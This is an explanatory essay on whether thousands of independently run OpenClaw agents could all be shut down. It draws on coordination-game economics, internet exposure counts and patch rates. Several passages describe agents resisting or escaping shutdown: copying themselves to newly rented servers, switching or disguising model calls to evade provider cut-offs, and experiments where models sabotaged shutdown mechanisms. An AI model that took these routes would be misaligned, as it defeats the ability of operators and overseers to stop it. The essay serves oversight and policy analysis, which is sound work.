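# Can AI agents run by thousands of independent operators all be shut down?

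## What it means to shut down a population of agents

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. It can read and send email, run commands on a computer, browse the web and spend money. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it and can switch it off. Some agents run on the servers of the companies that sell them. Many others are self-hosted, meaning the agent software runs on a machine its operator owns or rents, even if the model it calls runs elsewhere. Much self-hosting uses OpenClaw, a free program released in January 2026 that soon became the fastest-growing project on the code-sharing site GitHub, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recount in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government.

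An operator can usually stop their own agent within a minute. It is much less clear whether anyone could stop all the agents of one kind. If a flaw in the software let criminals take over the agents, thousands of people would each have to switch off their own. Some would be careless or unwilling, some would be unreachable because they stopped using their email address years ago, and a few would have died.

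### What an agent is made of

Ines, an invented operator, sells second-hand books. She rents a small server, installs OpenClaw on it, and has the agent answer buyers, watch other dealers' prices and order stock. Her agent has six parts, and she does not fully control all of them.

| Part | In Ines's case | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A large language model that the agent reaches over the internet | The model provider |
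| Agent software | Her copy of OpenClaw | Ines |
| Instruction and memory files | A few text files in one folder | Ines, though the agent can rewrite them |
| Credentials | Passwords and digital keys for the model, her mailbox and her shop account | Ines holds them; the service that issued each one can cancel it |
| Machine | A rented virtual server | Ines, for as long as the hosting company lets her |
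| Money | Prepaid credit with the model provider and a debit card | Ines, through her bank |

The model can only plan. When asked to send an email, it produces a request, and the email goes out only if the agent software carries out that request using Ines's account. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how machines are halted, Perez (2026) concludes that because the software is a conventional program, conventional measures such as cancelling a key or cutting a connection stop it, whatever text the model produces.

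The model is also easy to replace. *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, a 2026 survey, lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek among those the software can call. Ines could instead download an open-weight model, whose files anyone can copy for free, and run it on her own hardware, where no model provider could cut her off.

The agent is hers because of its text files, which hold its persona, standing instructions and memories. The software gives the model the main ones at every turn. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay from March 2026, puts their size at about 50 kilobytes, less than a typical photograph. According to *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, the credentials are stored in plain text in the same folder as these files. ArchWiki, a handbook for users of the Arch Linux operating system, describes moving an OpenClaw agent to a new computer by installing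 the software there and copying that one folder. So destroying Ines's server destroys her agent only if nobody kept a copy of the folder.

An agent of this kind also acts without being asked. By default, OpenClaw runs the model every 30 minutes to work through a checklist (the "heartbeat"), and it can also run scheduled jobs. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) kept several such agents running for two weeks while twenty researchers tried to break them. The scheduled jobs often failed to run, and people triggered most of the agents' actions. The trial took place in February 2026, when the software was a few weeks old, so it is weak evidence about how much an agent does unprompted today.

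### Who can stop it

Suppose a malicious add-on causes Ines's agent to send fraudulent invoices to everyone in her address book. Six kinds of people and organisations can intervene.

Ines herself can log in and type a command to stop the agent. OpenClaw runs as a background service, and its *Daemon* manual page lists "stop" and "uninstall" as separate commands. A service that has been stopped but not uninstalled can start again when the machine reboots. If the service has frozen while starting up, the stop command can check that it has found the right process, end it, and confirm that it has gone. Ines can also cancel the keys and delete the server. She is the only one of the six who knows which orders are half finished.

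The model provider can refuse Ines's calls. The agent then can't plan, but its software and any action already under way keep running. If Ines has stored a key for a second provider, the agent can switch to that one. To cut off all agents of this type, a provider would first have to distinguish their calls from other calls. *Personality Self-Replicators* predicts that this would only partly work, since an agent can disguise its calls or switch models.

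Ines's hosting company can suspend her server, which stops the agent's software and heartbeat and makes its files unavailable for as long as the suspension lasts. But if she has a backup of the agent's folder, she can start it again with another company the same afternoon. If she had run the agent on an old laptop at home, no hosting company could have shut it down.

A network provider can block the server's traffic, which stops the invoices but leaves the program running. An agent with a model on the same machine could keep working on local files, and any agent could resume when the connection came back. Blocking an agent at home would also cut off the household's phone calls and schoolwork that use the same line.

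If an operator's bank blocks her card, her agent can keep running until the next server bill falls due or the prepaid model credit runs out. Payment companies are getting better at detecting agents. Reid and colleagues report that with Mastercard's Agent Pay, which reached Australia in January 2026, the merchant and the banks can each recognise that an agent made a purchase. But a monthly server charge on an ordinary card looks like any other. An agent that pays in cryptocurrency needs no bank. In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a speculative design work about agents that run on blockchains, Hu and Fangting (2026) observe that such an agent freezes when its wallet is empty and revives when anyone pays money in, even decades later.

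Finally, a court or a police force may be able to seize the server or order any of these companies to act. It might also disable the software from outside without Ines doing anything, which is known as remote removal. That takes legal power and a way into the machine. *Personality Self-Replicators* suggests that security flaws in the agent software could provide a way in, but notes that developers are patching them quickly. Those patches keep out the police as well as thieves.

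Perez also lists six places where agents can be halted, sorted by location instead of by actor: the model, the interfaces to tools, the server that runs the program, the servers that run the model, the chips, and the electricity supply. A halt at any one of them leaves something running elsewhere, and none can recall an invoice that a customer has already received.

For a population, the number of agents each party can act on matters most. Ines can stop her own agent more completely than anyone else can, but she can't stop any others. A large model provider can act on many thousands of agents in an hour, but it removes only their access to its models, which can be replaced. A shared dependency is a service that many agents need and whose withdrawal stops them together. How well withdrawing it works depends on how quickly the agents' operators, or the agents themselves, can find a substitute.

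### From one agent to a population

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish stopping a component from stopping the process it belongs to. If a thousand copies of an agent are sending false invoices, stopping one operator's copy protects that operator's customers but barely reduces the fraud. Stopping the fraud takes an aggregate shutdown, which means stopping all the agents in a population, or a stated share of them, within a stated time and keeping them off. The agents still running after the attempt are called the remainder. A claim that "the agents can be shut down" means little unless it specifies what share would stop, how quickly, whether they would stay off, and what harm the shutdown itself would do.

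The share of a population that has been shut down depends on whether one counts agents or operators. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million registered agents when security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind them, according to Reid and colleagues. That is an average of about 88 agents per person, though the number could vary widely from person to person. If 99 percent of those people obeyed a request to stop, 170 would not, and if each of the 170 ran 5,000 agents, more than half the agents would still be running. A shutdown target therefore has to specify agents or operators, and for most purposes it should be agents.

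The speed of a shutdown matters because an agent keeps acting while its operator decides what to do. An agent with a 30-minute heartbeat takes 48 turns a day, or 336 if its operator takes a week to read a warning. A week might be fast enough for a slow nuisance such as spam, but it is too slow for agents that are breaking into other computers.

A shutdown that looks successful on the first day may not last. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes revoking an agent's access, which ends the current session, from deprovisioning it, which permanently removes its identity and all its permissions. An agent that has only lost its session may keep its registration and the trust other systems place in it, so it remains a dormant threat. The same is true of a population that stopped because one model provider refused its calls. Almost all the agents would be off an hour later, but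 half might be running again within a month on a different model.

Stopping an agent can also do damage. Ines's agent may have paid a supplier but not yet told the buyer that the book is on its way. Perez compares the problem with a chemical plant, where operators must shut things down in a set order because a sudden halt can cause the release they fear. Similarly, a halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions already sent, and a clean stop has to close each of them. An abrupt stop may also corrupt the logs that investigators need. These harms add up across a population, and Sienicki and Sienicki point out that organisations which depend on a system may find it very hard to switch off, even with full legal authority and physical access.

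A stop mechanism can also be abused. In one case from *Agents of Chaos* that Perez cites, a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's, and the agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. Attackers would have a strong reason to steal a command that could stop every agent at once.

These aims conflict. A provider that cuts everyone off without notice stops a large share of the agents quickly, but it harms people like Ines whose agents were doing nothing wrong. Giving a month's notice spares them, but it also gives every other operator a month to move their agents elsewhere.

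Research on interrupting many agents predates this software, but it addressed a different problem. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues studied what agents learn from interruptions. They imagined two self-driving cars on a narrow road. The passenger in the front car often brakes by hand, except when the car behind is so close that he fears a collision. Braking slows both cars, so the car behind learns to follow too closely, and the passenger no longer dares to brake. The paper sets out conditions under which agents learn the same values for their actions whether or not people interrupt them. It treats the switch itself as easy, stating that "installing a kill switch is no technical challenge". That is reasonable for a car with a passenger in it, but the paper did not address how thousands of separate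 owners would coordinate a stop.

### Why an agent keeps running

An agent can end up in the remainder for quite different reasons, and a measure that deals with one may do nothing about another.

The simplest case is that the owner refuses. Ines has read the warning, believes her copy is clean, and would lose a week's sales by stopping. Perez notes that the party who profits from a system may have no incentive to interrupt it. More warnings will not change her mind, so someone at another layer has to act, or the law has to change the consequences of refusing.

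The owner may also be unreachable. Ines would gladly shut her agent down, but nobody knows it is hers. Reid and colleagues write that commercial platforms can issue identities to the agents they host, but self-hosted agents have no comparable issuer, and nobody can compel them to carry an identity. Ines's hosting company and model provider do have her contact details, so a warning could reach her if they were willing to pass it on and she checks the address she signed up with.

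An unattended agent still has an owner, but the owner no longer watches or maintains it. For example, Ines closes the shop and forgets the server, but her card is still charged and the heartbeat keeps running. She would not read a warning. Keys that expire unless someone renews them would stop such an agent, but they would do little against an owner determined to refuse a shutdown, who would renew them. If Ines dies, her heirs own an agent that they may never have heard of, but the hosting company can still delete it. An ownerless agent, which no living person or existing organisation can stop, requires more unusual conditions. Hu and Fangting describe how one might come about on a blockchain, through a death, a lost key, or the gradual dissolution of the group in charge.

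An agent may also come back after it has really been stopped. It may be set up as a background service that restarts with the machine. More troublingly, it may have copied itself. *Personality Self-Replicators* gives a harmless example in which an owner tells her agent to copy itself and goes to bed. While she sleeps, the agent uses her credentials to rent a second server, installs the public software, transfers its files and starts the new copy. If she later stops the original, the copy is unaffected.

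Evidence on whether an agent would do this against its owner's wishes is mixed. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs to finish a task, but warns that the set-ups were artificial and that nobody has real-world rates. By contrast, the agents that Shapira and colleagues tested frequently got stuck while setting themselves up and needed people to help. Models have improved a good deal since then, so this lack of competence is not a reliable safeguard.

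Finally, some agents run without anyone knowing they exist. From outside, a stray copy looks like any other small web application that calls a language model, and nobody has a reason to investigate it if it does no visible harm. Reid and colleagues describe instances that an organisation believes it has decommissioned but that keep running as a "shadow population", using resources and taking actions in the organisation's name. Its staff could respond to a stop order by reporting, in good faith but wrongly, that every agent was off.

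## Why individual off switches do not add up to a collective one

Suppose 10,000 people each run one agent like Ines's, and all of them receive a warning to switch it off. Each person has a 99 percent chance of doing so, and nobody's decision affects anybody else's. On average, 100 agents would keep running, and 19 times out of 20 the number would fall between 80 and 120. The chance that all 10,000 stop is 0.99 to the power of 10,000, or about 2 in 10^44.

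For a 95 percent chance of a complete stop, each operator could fail to shut down their agents only about 5 times in a million. People are in hospital or on a long flight far more often than that, and confirming a failure rate that low would take hundreds of thousands of trial stops.

The 99 percent is coverage, the share of the population that a stop order or a cut-off can reach, multiplied by compliance, the share of the reached agents that stop. If a warning reaches 90 percent of 10,000 agents and 99 percent of those stop, 1,090 agents remain, and 1,000 of them belong to people who never heard the warning. Persuading every reluctant recipient would remove only the other 90, so the organisers would do better to look for missing addresses.

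Operators also fail together. If the warning goes out through a single mailing list that fails completely one time in 200, and 99.5 percent of the operators who receive it stop their agents, each operator's overall chance of stopping is still 99 percent, and an average of about 100 agents would still be left running. But in 199 attempts out of 200 about 50 would remain, and in the other one all 10,000 would. A second, unrelated channel with the same failure rate would cut the chance of all 10,000 continuing to run to 1 in 40,000.

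Differences in operator size have a similar effect. Suppose one company runs 2,000 of the 10,000 agents and 8,000 people run one each. The average number left running is again 100. Usually about 80 are left, but one time in a hundred the company fails to stop its agents and about 2,080 are left. Contacting that company can stop as many agents as contacting 2,000 individuals.

### What the remainder can still do

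Whether 100 leftover agents matter depends on the kind of harm they cause. If the agents are sending spam, the damage is roughly proportional to their number. Shutting down 99 percent of them would remove about 99 percent of the damage, which most people would call a success.

Now suppose each agent holds a copy of a hospital's stolen patient records and might publish them. A single agent publishing them would do all the damage. If each of the 100 surviving agents has a 5 percent chance of publishing, the chance that at least one does is more than 99 percent. That chance falls to 5 percent only when a single agent is left.

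Other harms need a minimum number of agents acting together. Suppose it takes 500 to flood a shop's website with so much traffic that customers can't reach it. The 100 or so agents left running would be too few to do this, and if operators fail independently, there is practically no chance that 500 will be left. But the broken mailing list or the one big company could leave enough agents running for an attack. For this kind of harm, shared failures and large operators therefore matter much more than a few stubborn individuals.

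### Survivors that copy themselves

If the survivors can copy themselves, as in the example from *Personality Self-Replicators* where an agent rents a second server overnight, their population can recover after the shutdown. If 100 survivors doubled every week, there would be 200 after one week and 6,400 after six, and the population would be back to 10,000 before the end of the seventh. A shutdown that left only ten agents would delay this by a little over three weeks.

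To prevent regrowth, defenders have to remove agents faster than the agents copy themselves. Suppose each agent makes *c* copies a week on average, and defenders then remove a share *r* of all the agents, including the new copies. After a week, a population of *N* becomes (1 + *c*)(1 − *r*)*N*, which is smaller than *N* only if *r* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). If the population would double weekly without removals, *c* is 1, so defenders must remove more than half of all the agents every week. If copying and removal are continuous, the equivalent condition for weekly doubling is that defenders remove each agent in less than about ten days on average.

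Slowing the copying also helps. If hosting companies checked new customers more carefully and the average agent made only one copy of itself a month, or 0.25 a week, removing just over 20 percent of agents a week would be enough.

If defenders only have the staff to remove a fixed number of agents each week, a small difference in capacity can decide the outcome. When 100 agents survive and their number doubles each week, a team that removes 110 a week leaves 90 after the first week, 70 after the second and 30 after the third, and removes the rest in the fourth. A team that removes 90 a week leaves 110, 130 and 170 after the same three weeks, and 2,650 after eight. If the first team had started a week later, with 200 agents, the number would have kept growing.

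A very small remainder might also die out by luck. If agents are removed at 90 percent of the rate at which they copy, the population grows on average, but a single survivor and all its descendants have a 90 percent chance of eventually disappearing. For 100 survivors, the chance is about 3 in 100,000. Weekly doubling is an assumption for the arithmetic, and real copies need servers, keys and money, any of which could run short. But if agents can copy themselves at all, removal has to continue for weeks after the initial shutdown.

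### Weakest links and best shots

Each operator's chance of stopping depends partly on what it expects other operators to do, although we have treated it as a fixed number so far. Economists have studied this kind of dependence for decades.

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) examines how people provide a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they helped provide it. Its example is Anarchia, a circular island with no government. Each citizen owns a wedge of land and decides how high to build the dike on their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dike and floods everyone, so the island's protection equals the smallest contribution. Hirshleifer called this the weakest-link rule. Under a summation rule, the contributions add up, as when citizens pay into a common fund. Under a best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts.

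Stopping agents can follow any of these rules. Spam follows the summation rule, since every agent that stops reduces it a little. Voluntary stopping is a weakest-link problem if any one agent could publish the patient records. A cut-off by one party able to reach every agent is closer to a best shot, because one success is enough and further attempts add nothing. But if the agents can switch among three model providers, all three must refuse them, so the providers also face a weakest-link problem, though a far more manageable one than a problem with 10,000 participants.

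Hirshleifer concluded that people fall furthest short of the ideal under the best-shot rule, less far under summation, and least far under the weakest-link rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the same pattern in experiments where players moved in turn. Under the weakest-link rule, a citizen of Anarchia who neglects the dike floods their own house, whereas under the best-shot rule everyone can hope that somebody else will act. A model provider that could cut off a dangerous population of agents might wait for a hosting company to do it, so that the hosting company gets the complaints from innocent customers.

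Economist Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004) applies the three rules to computer systems whose reliability depends on many people's work. In his model, each person weighs the benefit of a working system against the cost of their own effort. When reliability depends on total effort, the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the others free ride. In the weakest-link case, the person with the lowest ratio sets the level of effort for everyone.

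Adding people to a weakest-link system therefore makes it less reliable if the effort is harder for some than for others, since a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom it is very hard. Varian found that the number of people makes no difference if everyone is identical. Ten booksellers who stop their agents might each lose a week's sales at most, but a group of 10,000 operators may well include one whose agent schedules the nurses on a hospital ward.

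### One operator's decision

Suppose stopping would cost Ines $400 in lost sales. If every operator stops, the scare about fraudulent agents ends and her customers trust her again, which is worth $1,000 to her. If even one carries on, the scare continues and she loses $400 for nothing. Stopping is therefore worthwhile for her only if she thinks there is more than a 40 percent chance that all the others will stop.

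With one other operator, that is a modest amount of trust. With 9,999 others deciding independently, Ines would have to believe that each of them was more than 99.99 percent likely to stop. She could sensibly leave her agent running even if she is honest, well informed and wants the shutdown to succeed. The two stable outcomes are that everybody stops or that nobody does. Economists call these Nash equilibria because no operator could do better by changing only their own choice.

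Her position is different if the agents are sending spam. Suppose a complete stop is again worth $1,000 to her and each agent causes one ten-thousandth of the nuisance. By stopping she gains 10 cents and loses $400, whatever anyone else does. A promise that all the others will stop would persuade her in the weakest-link case, but not here. To get her to stop, someone has to lower her cost of stopping or raise her cost of continuing.

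### What happened in the laboratory

The best-known experiments on the weakest-link problem are in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990). *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) gives the design and the numbers. Students at Texas A&M University, mostly in groups of 14 to 16, each chose an effort level from 1 to 7 without talking to one another. Each student received 60 cents a round, plus 20 cents for each unit of the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents for each unit of their own effort. Each earned $1.30 if all chose 7 and 70 cents if all chose 1, but a student who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 earned 10 cents.

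After each round, the students normally learned only the group's lowest choice. The larger groups first played with a cost for effort, then in most sessions without one, and then with the cost restored. Afterwards, some students played in pairs.

| Group | Cost of each unit of effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 14 to 16 people | 10 cents | 72% reached the lowest effort within 10 rounds |
| 14 to 16 people | Nothing | 96% reached the highest effort by round 5 |
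| 14 to 16 people | 10 cents again | 84% reached the lowest effort within 5 rounds |
| Pairs, same partner throughout | 10 cents | 90% reached the highest effort within 7 rounds |
| Pairs, new partner each round | 10 cents | No clear trend |

The students evidently understood the game, since nearly all chose 7 when it cost them nothing. They also had good reason to want the $1.30 outcome. But a person who chooses 7 in a large group is betting that every other member will do the same, and Crawford argues that this bet looks worse as the group grows. Their recent near-perfect coordination did not help once the cost came back.

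Groups larger than 16 did no better. Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2011), in *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, ran the same game for 30 rounds with groups of 8 and 24. Some groups of 8 coordinated on the highest effort, but none of the groups of 24 did.

Van Huyck and his co-authors also ran a version in which pay depended on the group's median effort, so that a single low choice could not ruin the result. Groups of nine settled near their first median instead of sliding to the lowest effort. This gives some reason to think that a shutdown that can tolerate a few holdouts is easier to sustain than one that needs everybody. The comparison is not clean, though, because the median game's pay scale also imposed much heavier losses for straying far from the group, as Devetag and Ortmann (2006) point out in *When and Why?*, a survey of this research.

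### Orders, penalties, payments and visibility

A public order to stop can change what operators expect of one another even before anyone enforces it. Ines learns what she should do and that everyone else has been told the same. Devetag and Ortmann describe an experiment in which a recommendation from the experimenter was enough to produce the better outcome, though the game had only two players. Varian makes a similar point about law, where a standard of care gives people who want to match one another an obvious level to aim for. He favours a negligence rule, under which those who met the standard owe nothing and those who fell short pay for the others' losses. Strict liability, which ignores how careful people were, does not in general produce enough effort in the weakest-link case.

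Penalties work better than disapproval. In *Efficiency and Punishment in a Coordination Game* (Le Lec, Rydval and Matthey, 2014), groups of eight played eight rounds of the weakest-link game, and average effort fell from about 5 to about 2. In the next eight rounds, some groups could fine low contributors, paying 10 cents for every 20 cents they took away. Other groups could only send points expressing disapproval, and a third set carried on as before. Average effort in the final round was 3.9 with fines, 2.6 with disapproval and 2.1 with neither. About a third of the groups with fines came close to the best possible result, another third improved considerably, and the rest did not.

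A fine on agent operators would have to account for the chance of getting caught. If the authorities caught one in ten operators who kept their agents running, the fine would need to exceed $4,000 to outweigh Ines's $400 saving. Self-hosted agents are not required to have an identity, so the chance of detection could be far lower.

Exclusion had the most striking effect in these experiments. When Riedl and colleagues let players refuse to interact with those who contributed little, groups of both 8 and 24 quickly reached the highest effort and stayed there, and welfare was 40 to 60 percent higher than without the option. Shops and payment companies could similarly refuse to deal with agents whose operators ignored a stop order. But in the experiment a player's earnings depended only on the people they still dealt with, so an excluded player could no longer reduce the others' earnings. Excluding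 an agent would put pressure on its operator but wouldn't protect anyone from the agent, which could still publish the patient records.

Compensation directly addresses the cost of stopping. Almost everyone chose high effort when it was free, which suggests that paying Ines her $400 would help a great deal. Paying every operator would take $4 million if each lost the same amount. The payment should depend on her own agent stopping. *Competition among public good providers for donor rewards*, a study of outside funding for shared projects, summarises earlier experiments in which equal payments to everyone did not raise contributions but payments in proportion to effort did. Letting one member divide the group's joint earnings is not a substitute, since Karakostas reports that this raised cooperation under the summation and best-shot rules but had no effect under the weakest-link rule. Payment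 could also lead people to start agents just to be paid for stopping them, much as Varian warns that generous damages may lead people to seek out an injury.

Making compliance visible can help or hurt. In Varian's model, if one person acts first and the other can see it, the two end up at the best level that the less motivated of them will accept. An announcement that the largest operators have already stopped might work this way. Devetag and Ortmann report that groups can keep up high effort as they grow if they start small, coordinate well, and then add members who know the group's history. But the students in the original experiments heard the lowest choice after every round, and learned that somebody was always letting them down. According to Crawford, showing them everyone's choices made little difference. A daily notice that 100 agents are still running could persuade others to switch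 theirs back on.

Operators could also make their promises conditional. In *Institution formation in weakest-link games*, Caparrós, Blanco and Finus (2025) let members of groups of eight join a pact, see how many others had joined, and then confirm or withdraw. If everyone who had joined confirmed, each proposed an effort level and the pact automatically applied the lowest proposal to all members, so nobody in the pact could contribute more than the others. These pacts stopped the usual decline in effort, though the groups still fell short of the best outcome. For agents, the equivalent would be a service that switches off all participating agents simultaneously once enough operators have signed up. Ines would then not risk being the only member to stop. However, a single refusal at the confirmation stage dissolved the experimental pact, and a population of 10,000 would need a rule that tolerates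 some refusals.

### How far operators resemble the players

Devetag and Ortmann conclude from their survey that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. The conditions they list as helping coordination include small groups, low effort costs, repeated dealings with the same people and the chance to talk beforehand. Thousands of operators who don't know each other and would each lose money by stopping have few of these advantages, so the experiments in which coordination failed seem a better guide to their behaviour.

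Even so, an emergency shutdown may happen only once, and people cooperate more in the first round than in later ones. In the first round run by Le Lec and colleagues, the highest effort was the most common choice, and fewer than a tenth of players chose the lowest. The average choice was about 5, but the average group minimum was only about 2, because in a group of eight somebody usually chose a low number. Hirshleifer also thought that disasters bring out unusual selflessness, because people see that survival may depend on each of them doing their part. An operator who has received an automated warning about a software flaw is unlikely to think that survival is at stake.

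The experiments are too optimistic in other respects. Every player knew the rules, heard the results and preferred the outcome in which everyone made the highest effort. An operator who profits from fraud has no such preference, so reassurance about what others will do is useless. Operators who can't be reached and owners of unattended agents won't make a decision at all. The closest evidence about them is how owners of infected computers behaved during the long clean-ups of the Conficker and Mirai botnets.

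## Self-hosted OpenClaw agents in 2026

The record of how owners look after AI agents is short, and most of it concerns OpenClaw. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released the program in November 2025 as Clawdbot, a weekend project that ran on a Mac and carried out instructions sent over WhatsApp. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised trademark concerns, and the project was renamed Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw two days later, according to *ASTELD*. Researchers later used the three names to estimate how old each copy was.

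OpenClaw is open source, so anyone can run it without registering and connect it to a model of their choice. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) reports that the program retries failed model calls and can fall back on an alternative, so a single refusal doesn't necessarily stop it.

An owner can stop their own OpenClaw agent with one command, but nobody has a command that stops all of them. In February 2026 a criminal offered access to a British chief executive's computer for $25,000, with the executive's OpenClaw agent as the main selling point. According to VentureBeat, the company's security staff had no central way to turn off OpenClaw agents and could not list the other copies in the organisation.

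An OpenClaw agent keeps running if its owner does nothing, as long as its machine is on and its model responds. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) describes the program's main loop, in which it waits for a message, a scheduled job or the heartbeat, responds, and then waits again. No step in the loop checks whether the owner is still around.

### How many there are

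OpenClaw has no register of users, so the published figures come from companies that scan the internet. Each copy has a control panel, a web page where the owner manages the agent, and a scanner can find that page if the owner leaves it open to the internet. An "instance" in these counts is usually something that looks like OpenClaw and answers at a particular internet address.

The security rating firm SecurityScorecard first searched for OpenClaw instances by the page titles of their control panels and found 24,034. It then searched for the panels' browser-tab icon. By the time it published its report on 9 February, it had found 40,214 instances at 28,663 addresses, according to Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable*. The increase reflects both real growth and a better search. Only 23,505 of the 40,214 instances had an active control panel.

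Three days later, *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026) reported SecurityScorecard's latest total and noted that it was far above other counts reported the same day. A change in how the company counted probably explains much of the jump, since it is unlikely that 95,000 more people had installed the program and left it open to the internet in so short a time.

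The figure of 250,000 comes from a different source, a public "watchboard" that listed 250,586 instances when AI Insight Log's *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online* cited it. The same list had reached 605,904 when fanweixiao's *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard* described it in a notice that also promoted a commercial product for running agents. Such a list will keep growing if it retains addresses after agents have left them. An agent on a home connection whose address changes weekly would then add four or five entries a month.

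The half-million figure comes from a VentureBeat interview on 24 March, during which Etay Maor, an executive at the security company Cato Networks, ran a search on the scanning service Censys and read out "almost half a million". He had seen 230,000 the week before. A search of Censys data a week after the interview found only about 63,000. Maor's search had matched something other than live OpenClaw panels, unless more than four-fifths of the agents disappeared in seven days.

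Censys data provide the best series because one company's scanners collected them all. *OpenClaw in the Wild* (Censys) gives the January total, and *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) gives the March total. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the earliest and highest figures, and *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) gives the latest.

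| Date in 2026 | Instances | What the search matched |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | 2 | Exposed control panels |
| 31 January | 21,639 | Pages with "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control" as their title |
| 31 March | 63,070 | OpenClaw services on four ports, seen since 30 March |
| 7 April | 85,478 | Exposed control panels |
| July | More than 54,000 | Exposed control panels |

Even these searches differ. The 31 January search left out panels that already had the new name. The 31 March search covered only four ports, the numbered channels on which a machine accepts connections, so it missed panels that owners had moved to other ports. This limit may explain why the total appears to rise by more than a third in the following week. It also casts doubt on CyberDesserts' conclusion that exposure fell by 53 percent between February and March, which compares SecurityScorecard's 135,000 with the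 63,070 from Censys.

The drop of about 37 percent between April and July is more convincing, especially because the total amount of exposed AI software that Censys tracks rose by 63 percent in the nine months to July. Some owners probably lost interest and switched their agents off. Others may have closed the port, which removes an agent from the count but leaves it running.

### What the counts leave out

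These totals count neither agents nor owners, so nobody can work out from the 54,000 panels how many people to warn. SecurityScorecard's figures work out at 1.4 instances per address, since one machine can run several copies. One owner may rent ten servers, and Moltbook's 88 registered agents per person suggest how far agents can outnumber people. But an office may also have dozens of machines behind a single address.

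The scans also miss every agent whose panel is closed to the internet. The number missed depends partly on OpenClaw's default setting, which sources disagree about. SecurityScorecard reported that OpenClaw accepts connections from anywhere unless the owner restricts it, while Censys found that by default it accepts them only from the machine it runs on. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026), a review that checked SecurityScorecard's claims against the program's code, attributes the disagreement to two ways of installing OpenClaw. The ordinary installation accepts only local connections, while the version packaged for Docker, a system for running programs in isolated containers, accepts connections from the network.

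Owners who want to reach their agent from elsewhere can use an encrypted tunnel, which scanners can't see into. Censys noted that many had reportedly done so through the network company Cloudflare, but found no authoritative count. The visible agents are therefore a skewed sample that overrepresents rented servers and careless owners. The total population could be slightly larger than the visible one or many times larger. Methods exist for estimating hidden populations, but they need data that these scans alone don't provide.

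Finding a machine is also easier than finding its owner. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) reports roughly 134,000 exposed industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment such as pumps and generators. About 70 percent of them are on consumer and mobile networks, where the registration record often names the telephone company instead of the organisation that operates the equipment. A warning about an OpenClaw agent on a home connection would likewise have to go through the internet provider.

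### How quickly owners installed the January fix

At the end of January 2026, OpenClaw's developers fixed a serious flaw. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) explains that a web link could contain the address of an attacker's server, and the program would connect to it without asking the owner. The attacker then received the token that controls the agent and could run commands on the owner's machine. The security company Conscia points out that keeping the panel off the internet was no protection, because the attack went through the owner's browser.

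Version 2026.1.29, released on 29 January, fixed the vulnerability only for operators who installed it. VentureBeat reported in March that OpenClaw had no central way to distribute fixes and that most operators had not updated their copies.

*SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis* reports that 78 percent of exposed instances were running old versions in early February. This figure is based on the names in the panels' page titles, not on version numbers read from each machine. In SecurityScorecard's data, 39.5 percent of instances had the title "Clawdbot Control", 38.5 percent had "Moltbot Control" and 22 percent had "OpenClaw Control". The 78 percent is the sum of the first two. The inference is reasonable because the project took its present name on the day it released the fix, though some copies with the new name may also have been out of date.

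The 22 percent includes people who first installed OpenClaw in February and received the fix with it, so probably no more than 22 percent of the January owners whose panels were still visible had updated. But those owners had only eleven days to update, and the most careful ones may have also closed their panels, which would have removed them from the sample.

Another widely repeated figure, that 63 percent of deployments were vulnerable, is of little use because it is unclear what it is a percentage of. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports it and says attackers could take over 12,812 deployments. But 12,812 is 32 percent of the instances, 45 percent of the addresses and 55 percent of the active panels, so the 63 percent must refer to something else. In a separate study cited by Conscia, the researcher Maor Dayan confirmed that 5,194 of 42,665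 exposed instances, or 12 percent, were vulnerable. Confirming a weakness on each machine is stricter than inferring it from the software version, and Dayan may have tested for different flaws.

No published study appears to follow the same OpenClaw machines over several months and record when each one was updated. Censys has done this for other software. People running Jenkins, a tool for building and testing software, upgraded at a rate of 5 to 9 percent a month, and announcements of new flaws made little difference. At that pace, half of them would have upgraded after seven to fourteen months.

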